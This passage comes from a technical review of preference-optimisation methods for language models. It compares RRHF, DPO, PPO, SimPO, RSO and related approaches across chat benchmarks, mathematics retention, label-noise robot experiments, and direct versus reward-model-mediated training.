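| Llama 3 Instruct | Before preference training | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 6.9 |
| | RRHF | 31.3% | 28.4% | 26.5% | 6.7 |
| | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% | 7.0 |

DPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than RRHF's in all four settings, by 1.5 to 9.0 percentage points. RRHF's improvement was about half of DPO's in the two Base settings, 85% of it with Mistral Instruct and 37% with Llama 3 Instruct.

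The Mistral Instruct result is effectively a tie. Each win rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. RRHF was ahead on Arena-Hard, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. DPO's lead in the other settings is too large for the choice of test questions to explain. However, these error estimates do not cover differences between training runs, and the team does not report repeated runs.

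RRHF's length-controlled win rate for Llama 3 Base is uncertain, because a more detailed table in the same paper gives 10.8% instead of 12.1%. Both tables list the same AlpacaEval scores for RRHF and two other methods but assign them to different methods, so somebody probably mixed up the rows. DPO leads RRHF by either 6.1 or 7.4 points, depending on which table is correct.

The team later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment with labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. The better labels raised RRHF's length-controlled win rate by 6.6 points to 37.9% and DPO's by 7.9 points to 48.2%. These gains were nearly as large as the gain from switching from RRHF to DPO. The raw win rates were 31.6% for RRHF and 47.5% for DPO, a gap of 15.9 points. Length control reduced the gap to 10.3 points because DPO's answers were about 18% longer.

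Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between methods shrink as the data improves, but DPO's length-controlled lead over RRHF grew from 9.0 to 10.3 points.

### What held RRHF back

RRHF can rank many responses to one prompt, but this experiment gave it only two. The five responses in the Instruct settings form ten pairs, and a ranking loss over all of them could have trained the policy on how the middle three compare. The restriction also affected DPO, which can learn from longer rankings, but it probably hurt RRHF more because RRHF stops learning from a comparison once the order is right.

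The imitation term may have dominated from the start. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the policy ranks the pair wrongly, raising the response's log-probability by 1 lowers the ranking loss by 1/300 and the weighted imitation term by $\lambda$. Even at $\lambda = 0.1$, the smallest weight in the search, the imitation term's gradient with respect to this log-probability is 30 times as large as the ranking loss's. RRHF would then be little more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the training code averages the imitation term over tokens instead of summing it, the ranking loss's gradient is ten times as large as the imitation term's at this weight.

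Like RRHF, SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token and uses no reference model. But it applies DPO's logistic loss to the difference, requires a margin between the responses, and has no imitation term. When Meng and colleagues removed the margin, SimPO still scored 16.8% with Mistral Base and 30.9% with Mistral Instruct, ahead of both RRHF and DPO. Length averaging and the lack of a reference model therefore can't explain RRHF's lower scores.

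Adding an imitation term to SimPO on the relabelled Llama pairs cut its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, not far above RRHF's 37.9%. Imitation seems to explain much of RRHF's weakness on chat benchmarks.

The same term can protect skills that preference training would otherwise damage. Adding it to SimPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 55.7% to 64.1%. RRHF also kept more of this ability than DPO in every Llama experiment:

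| Setting | Before preference training | After RRHF | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.1% | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3 Base | 46.3% | 44.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7% | 66.1% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, new labels | 68.7% | 58.7% | 54.5% |

DPO lost almost 19 points with Llama 3 Instruct, the setting in which it led RRHF most clearly on chat. With Mistral Base, RRHF did far worse than DPO, dropping to 4.8%, and no other method fell nearly as low. Meng and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in prompt format may have lowered some mathematics scores, so RRHF's drop could well reflect answers in the wrong format rather than weaker arithmetic.

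The paper also shows that ranking responses well and writing good ones are different abilities. After DPO training, the implicit reward ranked many training pairs correctly, but in almost half of these the policy gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. RRHF directly trains the policy to give the preferred response the higher average, yet it produced weaker chat answers. RRHF's success at ranking other models' replies in its original experiments is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its own replies.

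### Dialogue where RRHF gained nothing

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the HH dialogue data. They scored the results with a public reward model that they had not used to train with any of the methods. They also had GPT-4 compare responses to 100 test prompts in both orders, and counted a tie when its two judgments disagreed.

| Method | Average reward | Against the supervised model: wins, ties, losses | Against the dataset's preferred replies: wins, ties, losses |
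|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | | |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29, 37, 34 | 28, 33, 39 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 | 55, 21, 24 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 54, 33, 13 | 55, 18, 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 | 57, 21, 22 |

RRHF did no better than supervised fine-tuning. Its 29 wins and 34 losses are consistent with equal quality, whereas DPO won more than three times as often as it lost. The gap between RRHF and DPO is much wider here than in most of the SimPO settings. It is also hard to reconcile with the original RRHF experiments, where RRHF tied with PPO on the same dataset.

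Xu and colleagues do not report RRHF's settings or say which responses it trained on, so RRHF and DPO may not have had identical pairs. This makes the result weaker evidence than the SimPO comparison. If RRHF trained only on the dataset's two replies per prompt, its failure would fit the RRHF team's finding that training on those replies alone made Alpaca worse.

Xu and colleagues gave DPO more attention than RRHF, sweeping its batch size, training for two passes and testing three values of $\beta$ on HH. The average reward was 0.609 at 0.05, 0.611 at 0.1 and 0.597 at 0.2. It varied by only 0.014 across this fourfold range of $\beta$, compared with the 0.088 gap between DPO and RRHF. Erasing DPO's lead here would take an unlucky choice of some other setting.

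The team took the most care with PPO, and found that it benefited from normalising its estimates of how much better a response was than expected, from large batches, and from gradually updating the reference model. On introductory programming problems, these changes raised the share solved from 18.0% to 44.4%. In direct comparisons on HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42 to 30, and human judges preferred it by 45 to 29. This supports the suspicion that some earlier wins over PPO owed a lot to poor tuning of PPO.

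### Responses missing from the dataset

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO can favour responses that appear nowhere in its data. Their example has three possible responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The dataset has one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. If the trained policy gives these two responses the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

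$$\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b=0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that always produces $y_1$ therefore has the same loss as one that produces $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time. PPO could not end up with the second policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

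The example is less damaging to DPO than it looks, because it depends on a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly. A reward model trained on the one pair has no data about $y_3$, so it might score it 0.61 above $y_1$ by accident. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum for PPO would then be the same 10% and 90% split, so both DPO and PPO with a learned reward model can go wrong on unlabelled responses.

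PPO's KL penalty on fresh samples can limit the damage when the reward model overrates responses missing from the data. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, the reward model overrated some of these responses. PPO still kept their probabilities low, while DPO raised one from 0.11 to 0.23.

RRHF's imitation term rules out the bad solution for this prompt. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, the ranking loss is zero but the imitation term is $2.3\lambda$, which falls to zero only when the policy always gives $y_1$. The term protects prompts outside the dataset only through what the policy learns from the prompts inside it.

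Experiments on safety showed how much DPO depends on its data matching its reference model. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons labeled separately for safety and helpfulness, and again trained Llama-2-7B. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a public model trained on similar data.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
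| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general instruction model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The number of preference pairs alone does not explain how well DPO performed. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own responses before DPO raised safety by 16.4 points without any new labels. Removing some pairs also helped, so DPO did better with fewer labels, but helpfulness dropped when the pairs of two safe responses were removed as well.

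The iterated version trains on the policy's own new responses, labelled by a reward model. Each round's updated policy becomes the reference model for the next round. On HH dialogue, iteration raised the average reward but hardly changed GPT-4's judgments.

A more recent paper, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), also reports that iterated DPO consistently beats the offline version but uses more compute. In its experiments, a separate preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. Iterated DPO uses extra samples and a labelling model, so the dialogue table, where it leads RRHF, does not compare the two at equal sampling budgets.

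Xu and colleagues tested DPO on competitive programming by training the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContest dataset. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem. The researchers used public tests to select ten of these, then ran the ten on hidden tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterated DPO 3.2% and DPO none. The DPO model often produced meaningless code.

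On APPS, another programming dataset, the 13-billion-parameter version trained with DPO solved 12.8% of problems when the reference model was fine-tuned but only 0.24% when it was the pre-trained one. With PPO, the same change reduced the score from 15.1% to 13.8%.

Xu and colleagues did not test RRHF on safety or code, so it is unknown whether DPO would also beat it there. On CodeContest, RRHF might even have beaten DPO, because it would have kept imitating correct programs while learning from the comparisons, and imitation at least leaves a model able to write code.

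### Flipped labels and repeated runs

None of these language-model experiments shows how much RRHF varies between identical training runs. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* using a simulated robot, for which training takes little compute and the true reward is known.

The robot, called Ant, has four legs and had already learned to walk forward. The new task was to walk without using one leg, with a large penalty for using it. The original policy earned a reward of about 1,700 on this task, and a policy trained directly on the task earned 3,900.

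The team built a dataset of 1,280 pairs, each containing one 1,000-step recording from each policy, both from the same starting position. A simulated judge picked the better recording using the Bradley-Terry formula and the true rewards. These rewards differ so much that almost every label should be right. The team then made noisier versions by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random.

The table gives the average true reward of 25 trained policies, followed by its standard error. The supervised policy only imitates the preferred recordings.

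| Labels flipped | Supervised fine-tuning | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,287 ± 62 | 2,789 ± 285 | 3,528 ± 58 |
| 10% | 2,733 ± 45 | 1,730 ± 442 | 3,082 ± 80 |
| 20% | 2,345 ± 37 | 749 ± 498 | 2,530 ± 97 |
| 30% | 2,049 ± 33 | 330 ± 552 | 1,519 ± 140 |

With clean labels, DPO closed 83% of the gap between the original policy and the target, and RRHF closed about half. DPO's lead is 2.1 to 3.5 times its standard error in every row. DPO was also ahead on a mixed-quality dataset where many pairs came from a single policy, with 2,766 to RRHF's 2,245.

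Multiplying a standard error by the square root of 25, or 5, gives the spread between individual runs. With clean labels, this was about 1,400 for RRHF and 290 for DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, it was about 2,800 and 700. RRHF runs varied four to five times as much as DPO runs. At 30% flipped labels, RRHF averaged 330 with a spread of 2,800, so some policies must have ended far below the 1,700 they started from, while others probably did well. A single training run could have made RRHF look much better or worse than its average.

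Label noise also hurt DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, its average fell slightly below the untrained policy's, and plain imitation clearly beat it. DPO usually beat imitation on these tasks, but that advantage depended on more accurate labels.

Alfano and colleagues attribute RRHF's low scores partly to when its ranking loss stops. SLiC-HF has a similar loss but continues until the preferred response leads by a margin, and it scored 3,255 with clean labels. A variant whose ranking term never stops scored 3,774. These results are consistent with the theoretical concern about RRHF's ranking loss.

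### From a simulated robot to text

The robot task resembles preference training in some respects, because in both a competent starting policy has to change its style based on comparisons. But the robot recordings cover most situations the robot will meet, whereas a set of text responses covers almost nothing of what a language model could write.

This difference affected the results of Alfano and colleagues, who used an automated search to find new loss functions on the robot task. Some of the best ones kept widening the gap between preferred and rejected recordings, but performed poorly on language models. The team suspects that such losses over-optimise when data are sparse. A different method, which moved gradually from imitation to preference learning, worked well in both domains.

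The ranking of the standard methods also changed. SimPO beat DPO on the robot task with clean labels, but DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on all three combinations of model and dataset in the same team's language experiments. These experiments did not include RRHF.

The weakness that the zero-margin ranking loss causes in the robot experiments may well appear in text too, because the loss has the same shape in both domains. The size of RRHF's spread is much less likely to transfer, because it depends on the network, the learning rate and a penalty that can push the reward far below zero. The RRHF paper reports nearly identical rewards from three training runs of one language-model configuration, but those runs used consistent rankings from a reward model, with no flipped labels.

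### How much tuning could explain

R-DPO adds a term to DPO for the difference in length between the two responses. All recordings in the robot task have 1,000 steps, so that term is zero and the two losses are identical. They should give the same result, apart from chance, but Alfano and colleagues report an average of 2,606 for R-DPO and 3,528 for DPO with clean labels. This gap of 922 is larger than the 739 between DPO and RRHF. It presumably comes from different settings or from the code, and either could have affected RRHF too.

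RRHF's scores also suggest that the search for its settings was too narrow. As the imitation weight $\lambda$ increases, RRHF approaches supervised fine-tuning, so a thorough search should find a setting that scores roughly as well as supervised fine-tuning. Yet with 30% of labels flipped, supervised fine-tuning scored 2,049 and RRHF scored 330. The team tuned each method's own settings separately for each dataset, but they do not give the ranges and list only one learning rate for preference training. Because scores varied so much between runs, they may also have picked a setting that scored well by chance in the search and did badly when repeated.

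The highest learning rate in the SimPO search was $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the $2\times10^{-5}$ used in the original RRHF experiments. Meng and colleagues used that higher rate to fine-tune their Base models before preference training. The RRHF team also made three passes over the data, while the SimPO comparison used one for every method, so RRHF may have had too little training. For Llama 3 Base, Meng and colleagues also chose the sampling temperature by testing DPO and then used it for every method, which slightly favours DPO.

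More training might not close the gap. SimPO used the same low learning rates and a single pass, and still lost 12.3 points when the team added an imitation term, so stronger imitation might make RRHF's chat answers worse. The SimPO comparison is the best available evidence that DPO gets more than RRHF from a fixed set of pairs, and DPO's advantage on chat questions is likely a few percentage points. The much larger gap in the HH experiment deserves less weight because RRHF's settings are unknown.

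A fairer test could reuse the five responses that Meng and colleagues generated for each prompt. Both methods would train on the full ranking, RRHF's learning rates would go up to $2\times10^{-5}$, and each configuration would run with several random seeds.

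## The same labels used directly or through a reward model

ReST and the main version of RRHF learn from human labels through a reward model, whereas plain DPO trains on the labels directly. When the number of human labels is fixed, the comparison therefore depends partly on which approach learns more from each label. RRHF's reward rose from −1.31 to −1.02 with extra samples, which favours using a reward model, but that same model assigned the scores.

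### Choosing responses by rejection sampling

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) varied the loss and the source of the pairs independently. The three losses were DPO's logistic loss, SLiC's hinge loss without a reference model, and a hinge loss with one.

The study that introduced statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) combined each of three losses with three sources of pairs. *Human pairs* came straight from a labelled dataset, as in plain DPO. For *sampled pairs*, the supervised starting model wrote new responses, and a reward model trained on the human pairs labelled them. For *rejection-sampled pairs*, the source used in RSO, a statistical filter first selected which new responses to use. All nine combinations depend on the same human labels.

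The reason for the filter is statistical. DPO's loss estimates the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from pairs, and Liu and colleagues argue that the responses should ideally come from $\pi^*$ itself, whereas those in a human dataset come from a mixture of other models. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ before training, but its formula, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, shows how to approximate such samples with a reward model:

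1. The starting model generates 64 responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model compares each response with one randomly chosen baseline response. If it gives the response a probability $p$ of being better, the score is $r=\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so a 73% chance of winning means a score of 1.
3. The algorithm accepts each response with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the responses it has not yet accepted.
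4. Accepted responses leave the list, the algorithm recalculates $r_{\max}$, and it repeats the previous step until it has eight responses.
5. The eight responses form four pairs, and the reward model labels each pair.

The starting model generates a response with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the filter accepts it with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Multiplying the two gives the formula for $\pi^*$ without calculating the partition function. With only 64 candidates, the accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ only approximately, partly because the algorithm always accepts the top-scoring response.

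If four candidates score 0.9, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.1, their chances of acceptance on the first pass are 100%, 74%, 37% and 20% at $\beta=0.5$, and 100%, 22%, 0.7% and 0.03% at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the filter keeps only the highest-scoring responses, as best-of-$n$ does. With a very large $\beta$, it accepts almost everything. A small $\beta$ therefore suits a developer who trusts the reward model. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries and got the best results at 0.5. They set the coefficient in the DPO loss separately, at 0.05.

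### The source of the pairs mattered more than the loss

The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the reward model was a T5 model with 11 billion. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, with 93,000 human preferences, and responding to dialogues from the helpfulness part of HH. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, preferred the policy's response to the text used for supervised fine-tuning.

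| Task and loss | Human pairs | Sampled pairs | Rejection-sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO loss | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Summaries, hinge with reference model | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Summaries, hinge without reference model | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Dialogue, DPO loss | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, hinge with reference model | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Dialogue, hinge without reference model | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |

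Switching from human pairs to rejection-sampled pairs raised the win rate by 5.7 points on summaries and 16.5 on dialogue, averaged over the three losses. The best loss beat the worst by 3.8 points on summaries and 8.5 on dialogue, averaged over the three sources of pairs. Most of that difference came from the reference model, since the logistic loss beat the hinge loss that also used a reference model by only 0.9 points on summaries and 2.4 on dialogue.

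On dialogue, nearly all of the gain came from using new samples, and RSO's filter added little. On summaries the filter seems to matter more, but RSO also picked its 8 responses per prompt from 64, while the sampled pairs used only 8 to begin with. When Liu and colleagues put all 64 unfiltered responses through a knockout tournament and trained on every match, the DPO loss scored 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%. The same configuration of sampled pairs also appears to have scored 69.0% in one table and 68.5% in another, so a gap of less than a point means little.

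The paper also includes a rare direct test of ReST against DPO with the same labels. One round of ReST scored 34.4% on summaries and 15.6% on dialogue, well below plain DPO on human pairs, even though ReST had both new samples and a reward model. RAFT, which imitated the best response to each prompt, scored 53.8% and 25.0%.

However, this was a weak version of ReST. It had a single Improve step with a threshold of 0.7 on rescaled scores, whereas much of the gain in the original translation experiments came from raising the threshold repeatedly. The scores also depended on the random baseline response, so if that response was poor, every other response to the prompt scored highly. Unless the team rescaled scores within each prompt, the threshold would have favoured prompts with poor baselines. RAFT's lead of almost 20 points on summaries suggests that the threshold was a large part of ReST's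 problem.

### What else the reward model added

The reward model had 14 times as many parameters as the policy, so the sampled pairs could pass on some of the larger model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, the same size as the reward model. With the DPO loss, replacing human pairs with rejection-sampled pairs raised this policy's win rate from 85.0% to 86.0% on summaries and from 52.8% to 70.3% on dialogue. The gain on dialogue was as large as with the smaller policy. The gain on summaries shrank from 4.1 points to 1.0, although a policy that already wins 85% of the time has less room to improve.

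The sampled routes also had more data. Their prompts came from the supervised training set, which has 117,000 examples for summarisation. Four pairs per prompt would make about 468,000 pairs, five times the number of human preference pairs. The reported tests of the DPO loss coefficient used RSO's pairs on the summarisation task, so the chosen coefficient may not have suited plain DPO.

The size of the improvement depended heavily on the judge. On dialogue, with the smaller policy and the DPO loss, RSO's lead over human pairs was 35 points when judged by the reward model that had labelled RSO's pairs, 23 when judged by a different reward model trained on the same human data, and 17 when judged by PaLM 2-L, a more independent judge.

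Human raters compared the three sources side by side. With the DPO loss, they chose the RSO summary 48% of the time, the one from human pairs 21% and the one from unfiltered sampled pairs 10%. On dialogue the shares were 31%, 15% and 22%. The remaining cases had no clear favourite. The raters agreed with PaLM 2-L that RSO was best, but on summaries they preferred human pairs to sampled pairs. Using a reward model does not guarantee an improvement over direct training, even with the same loss.

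Liu and colleagues also tested the reward model on unlabelled prompts, using Reddit preferences to train policies for summarising news articles. Plain DPO scored 37.4%. When the reward model labelled summaries of the news articles, the score rose to 38.6% with sampled pairs and 39.7% with rejection sampling.

### The choice of dataset against the choice of algorithm

RSO keeps DPO's loss but changes the preference pairs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares DPO with the classic approach of training against a reward model, using the same labelled pairs and prompts for both. The starting model was Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the reward model was the same size. The scores are averages over six benchmark categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Tülu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

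| Dataset | Labelled pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback added 6.3 points with either algorithm. In a wider test of DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

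Data quality also mattered more than the number of pairs. DPO scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset, and 58.1 with 158,530 pairs from HH. On UltraFeedback, averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0, while using a single overall rating gave 60.3.

The algorithms differed little on average but more in particular skills. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety, 1.3 in reasoning and 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Preference training barely changed factual knowledge with either algorithm, which pulls the average difference towards zero. The results don't show how much of PPO's lead came from new samples and how much from its way of updating the policy.

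A better reward model had surprisingly little effect on the results of PPO training. When reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model on tasks that require long answers, a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the score by 5.8 points and a 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. After PPO training, however, the overall average was 62.2 with the smaller model and 62.8 with the larger. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. ReST might keep more of the best-of-16 improvement because it imitates filtered samples instead of running PPO, but this experiment did not include it.

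Adding labels did not reliably help either. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it scored 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with UltraFeedback labels alone. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the final policy's quality.

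Unlabelled prompts helped when they matched the test and the reward model was strong. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. With a mixture containing more mathematics and coding prompts, the overall average fell from 62.2 to 61.9 for the smaller reward model and from 62.8 to 62.4 for the larger.

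The team repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO scored 64.1, and PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9. The paper's text says that DPO did better here, but the reported score is higher for PPO.

### The same loss with and without new samples

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) trained three policies from 50,000 labels on each of four artificial tasks with known rewards. The first used DPO on the labelled pairs, the second used the DPO loss on its own new samples, labelled by a reward model, and the third used PPO with a reward model. The tasks rewarded a policy for using many different nouns, for using words from a fixed list, for writing text that is more probable under a larger model than under a smaller one, and for solving arithmetic expressions correctly.

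| Task | DPO on the labelled pairs | DPO loss on new samples | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 12 | 33.2 | 24.9 |
| Listed words | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Likelihood | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Arithmetic | −17.1 | −3.5 | −13.2 |

Training on new samples improved DPO's results on every task, but PPO did worse than plain DPO on two of the four, so the choice of loss still matters when a reward model is available. These tasks probably exaggerate the benefit of a reward model, because some of the rewards follow simple rules, such as favouring text with many nouns, which a network can learn more easily than what makes advice useful. The policies were also small, with 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for arithmetic.

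Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a similar comparison on four text datasets. They trained an offline policy on the labelled pairs and an online policy on its own latest samples, which were labelled by a preference model trained on the same pairs. Both policies used the IPO loss, and the policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model took the place of human annotators and judged the results.

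The online policy usually performed better than the offline policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best checkpoint was better on all four datasets. Its lead was clear on summaries and helpfulness, and smaller on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The team tried several settings for the offline policy and only one for the online policy, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the offline policy's weaker results. However, the online policy's settings had already been tuned extensively on summaries.

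The preference model's errors affected even online training. Its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data, and with enough training the quality of both policies peaked and then declined.

### Which new samples help

To test whether the responses themselves explained the difference, Tang and colleagues saved everything the online policy had trained on, shuffled it, and trained an offline policy on it. After shuffling, the responses no longer matched what the policy was currently producing. The new policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, except on Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the data slightly did not hurt performance, so the samples can be a little out of date.

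When the loss instead imitated the better response in each pair, as ReST and RAFT do, training on shuffled data matched online training. This is encouraging for ReST, which reuses the same samples over several Improve steps. However, the shuffled data came from a series of improving policies, and ReST has to generate new pools to get comparable data.

Better responses did not necessarily make better training data for the contrastive loss. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair. An offline policy trained on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, even though the online policy was far better. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better.

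This seems to contradict RSO, where moving the pairs closer to $\pi^*$ helped. The results probably differ because RSO selects only responses that the starting model wrote. The final online policy had moved much further from the starting model, so its pairs mostly compared responses that the starting model would rarely produce. RSO also falls between online and offline DPO, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) places it closer to online.

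### Why a detour through a reward model can help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the advantage of a reward model is puzzling. The reward model learns only from the labelled pairs, so it cannot contain more information about human preferences than they do, and generating new samples adds none. The paper proves that, for any number of pairs, training directly on the labels and training through a reward model lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the optimum.

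Their proposed explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes fewer examples to learn, and training against it limits the search to policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO searches through all policies, including many that fit the labels but are not the best under any simple rule. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, starting the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy and using DPO as the optimiser for both routes. These controls rule out a larger reward model or a different optimiser as the cause of a difference between the routes.

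*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that separate reward models usually generalise better than DPO's implicit reward, including on data like that used in training. It attributes this to the implicit reward's stronger dependence on superficial cues in individual tokens, and presents evidence against the idea that the implicit reward does worse because the model must learn to generate responses as well as judge them. This explanation is about how accurately a model ranks responses, while Swamy and colleagues try to explain the quality of the final policy, so both accounts could be partly right. The evidence that the advantage exists is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

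However, the two-stage route did worse than online DPO when Shi and colleagues restricted the reward model more severely than the policy.

### Do reward-model labels count towards the budget?

Singhal and colleagues count "gold" labels from the annotator against the budget, but not "silver" labels from the reward model. In their smaller experiments, each method had between 2,600 and 5,600 gold labels, depending on the task. Plain DPO used no silver labels, while DPO on new samples used 64,000.

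There is a good case for this way of counting, because silver labels take no annotator time and everything they reflect about human preferences comes from the gold labels. The extra work can also take little time; Liu and colleagues report that generating and ranking RSO's samples took less than 10% of total training time.

Sampling 64 responses to each of 117,000 prompts produces about 7.5 million responses, or 80 for every human label in the summarisation dataset. This may take a lot of compute if the policy is large and writes long answers. The reward model can add knowledge from its own pre-training, especially when it is much larger than the policy.

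The more serious objection is that DPO's loss can use the same samples as RAFT. On dialogue in the RSO experiments, RAFT scored 25.0% and plain DPO 24.0% at an equal label budget, but the DPO loss scored 39.6% when trained on sampled pairs. Counting only human labels would make RAFT's imitation loss look as good as DPO's, even though RAFT needed new samples to match plain DPO.

Matching the human labels across methods and reporting the compute used for sampling is therefore enough for a team choosing between complete procedures, but a team choosing between losses should also give every method the same reward model and the same responses. DPO then loses much of its simplicity because it also needs a reward model and a sampling stage. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise in which one batch of on-policy pairs is generated before training, which avoids repeated calls to a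 judge during training.

D2PO collects 1,600 gold labels at the start and another 1,000 to 4,000 during training, on the policy's later responses, using them to update both the reward model and the policy. With the same total number of labels, this produced higher rewards on the listed-words and likelihood tasks than collecting them all at the start, and reached the maximum reward sooner on the nouns task. The relabelling between Grow steps that Gulcehre and colleagues proposed for ReST could therefore be worth the labels it requires.

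## Imitating the best samples against learning from good and bad ones

Liu and colleagues tested ReST against DPO with equal labels, but their version of ReST had only one filtering step. No other experiment seems to compare the two methods at a matched budget. Several studies compare imitating good samples with learning to separate good samples from bad ones. Most of them use a simpler imitation method than ReST, which limits what their results show about ReST.

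### Eight times as much from the same mathematics problems

The largest reported benefit of bad samples comes from mathematics. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, started from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They gave GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro a real problem with its solution, then asked for a similar new problem and, after that, a step-by-step solution to it. They assumed these solutions were right, so a program could check any other solution to the same problem by comparing its final answer with theirs.

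The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, in four ways:

| Training | What the policy learned from |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The stronger models' solutions |
| Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) | The supervised model's own correct solutions |
| Standard DPO | A correct solution paired with a whole wrong one |
| Per-step DPO | A correct solution paired with a wrong one, cut off where it went wrong |

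RFT sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the supervised model and kept up to four different correct ones. This is close to one round of ReST. Because each solution scores either 0 or 1, every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions, so ReST's rising thresholds would change nothing. RFT mainly lacks a second round of sampling.

RFT did as well as supervised fine-tuning with twice as many synthetic problems. Per-step DPO did as well as supervised fine-tuning with eight times as many, on both GSM8K and MATH. Per-step DPO also beat RFT at every dataset size.

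Standard DPO did not improve on the supervised model, and it got worse as the number of problems grew. Tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent this. Pairing each correct solution with the wrong one whose text differed most from it helped somewhat, but per-step DPO still did better. Wrong answers were therefore useful only when the team chose carefully what to contrast.

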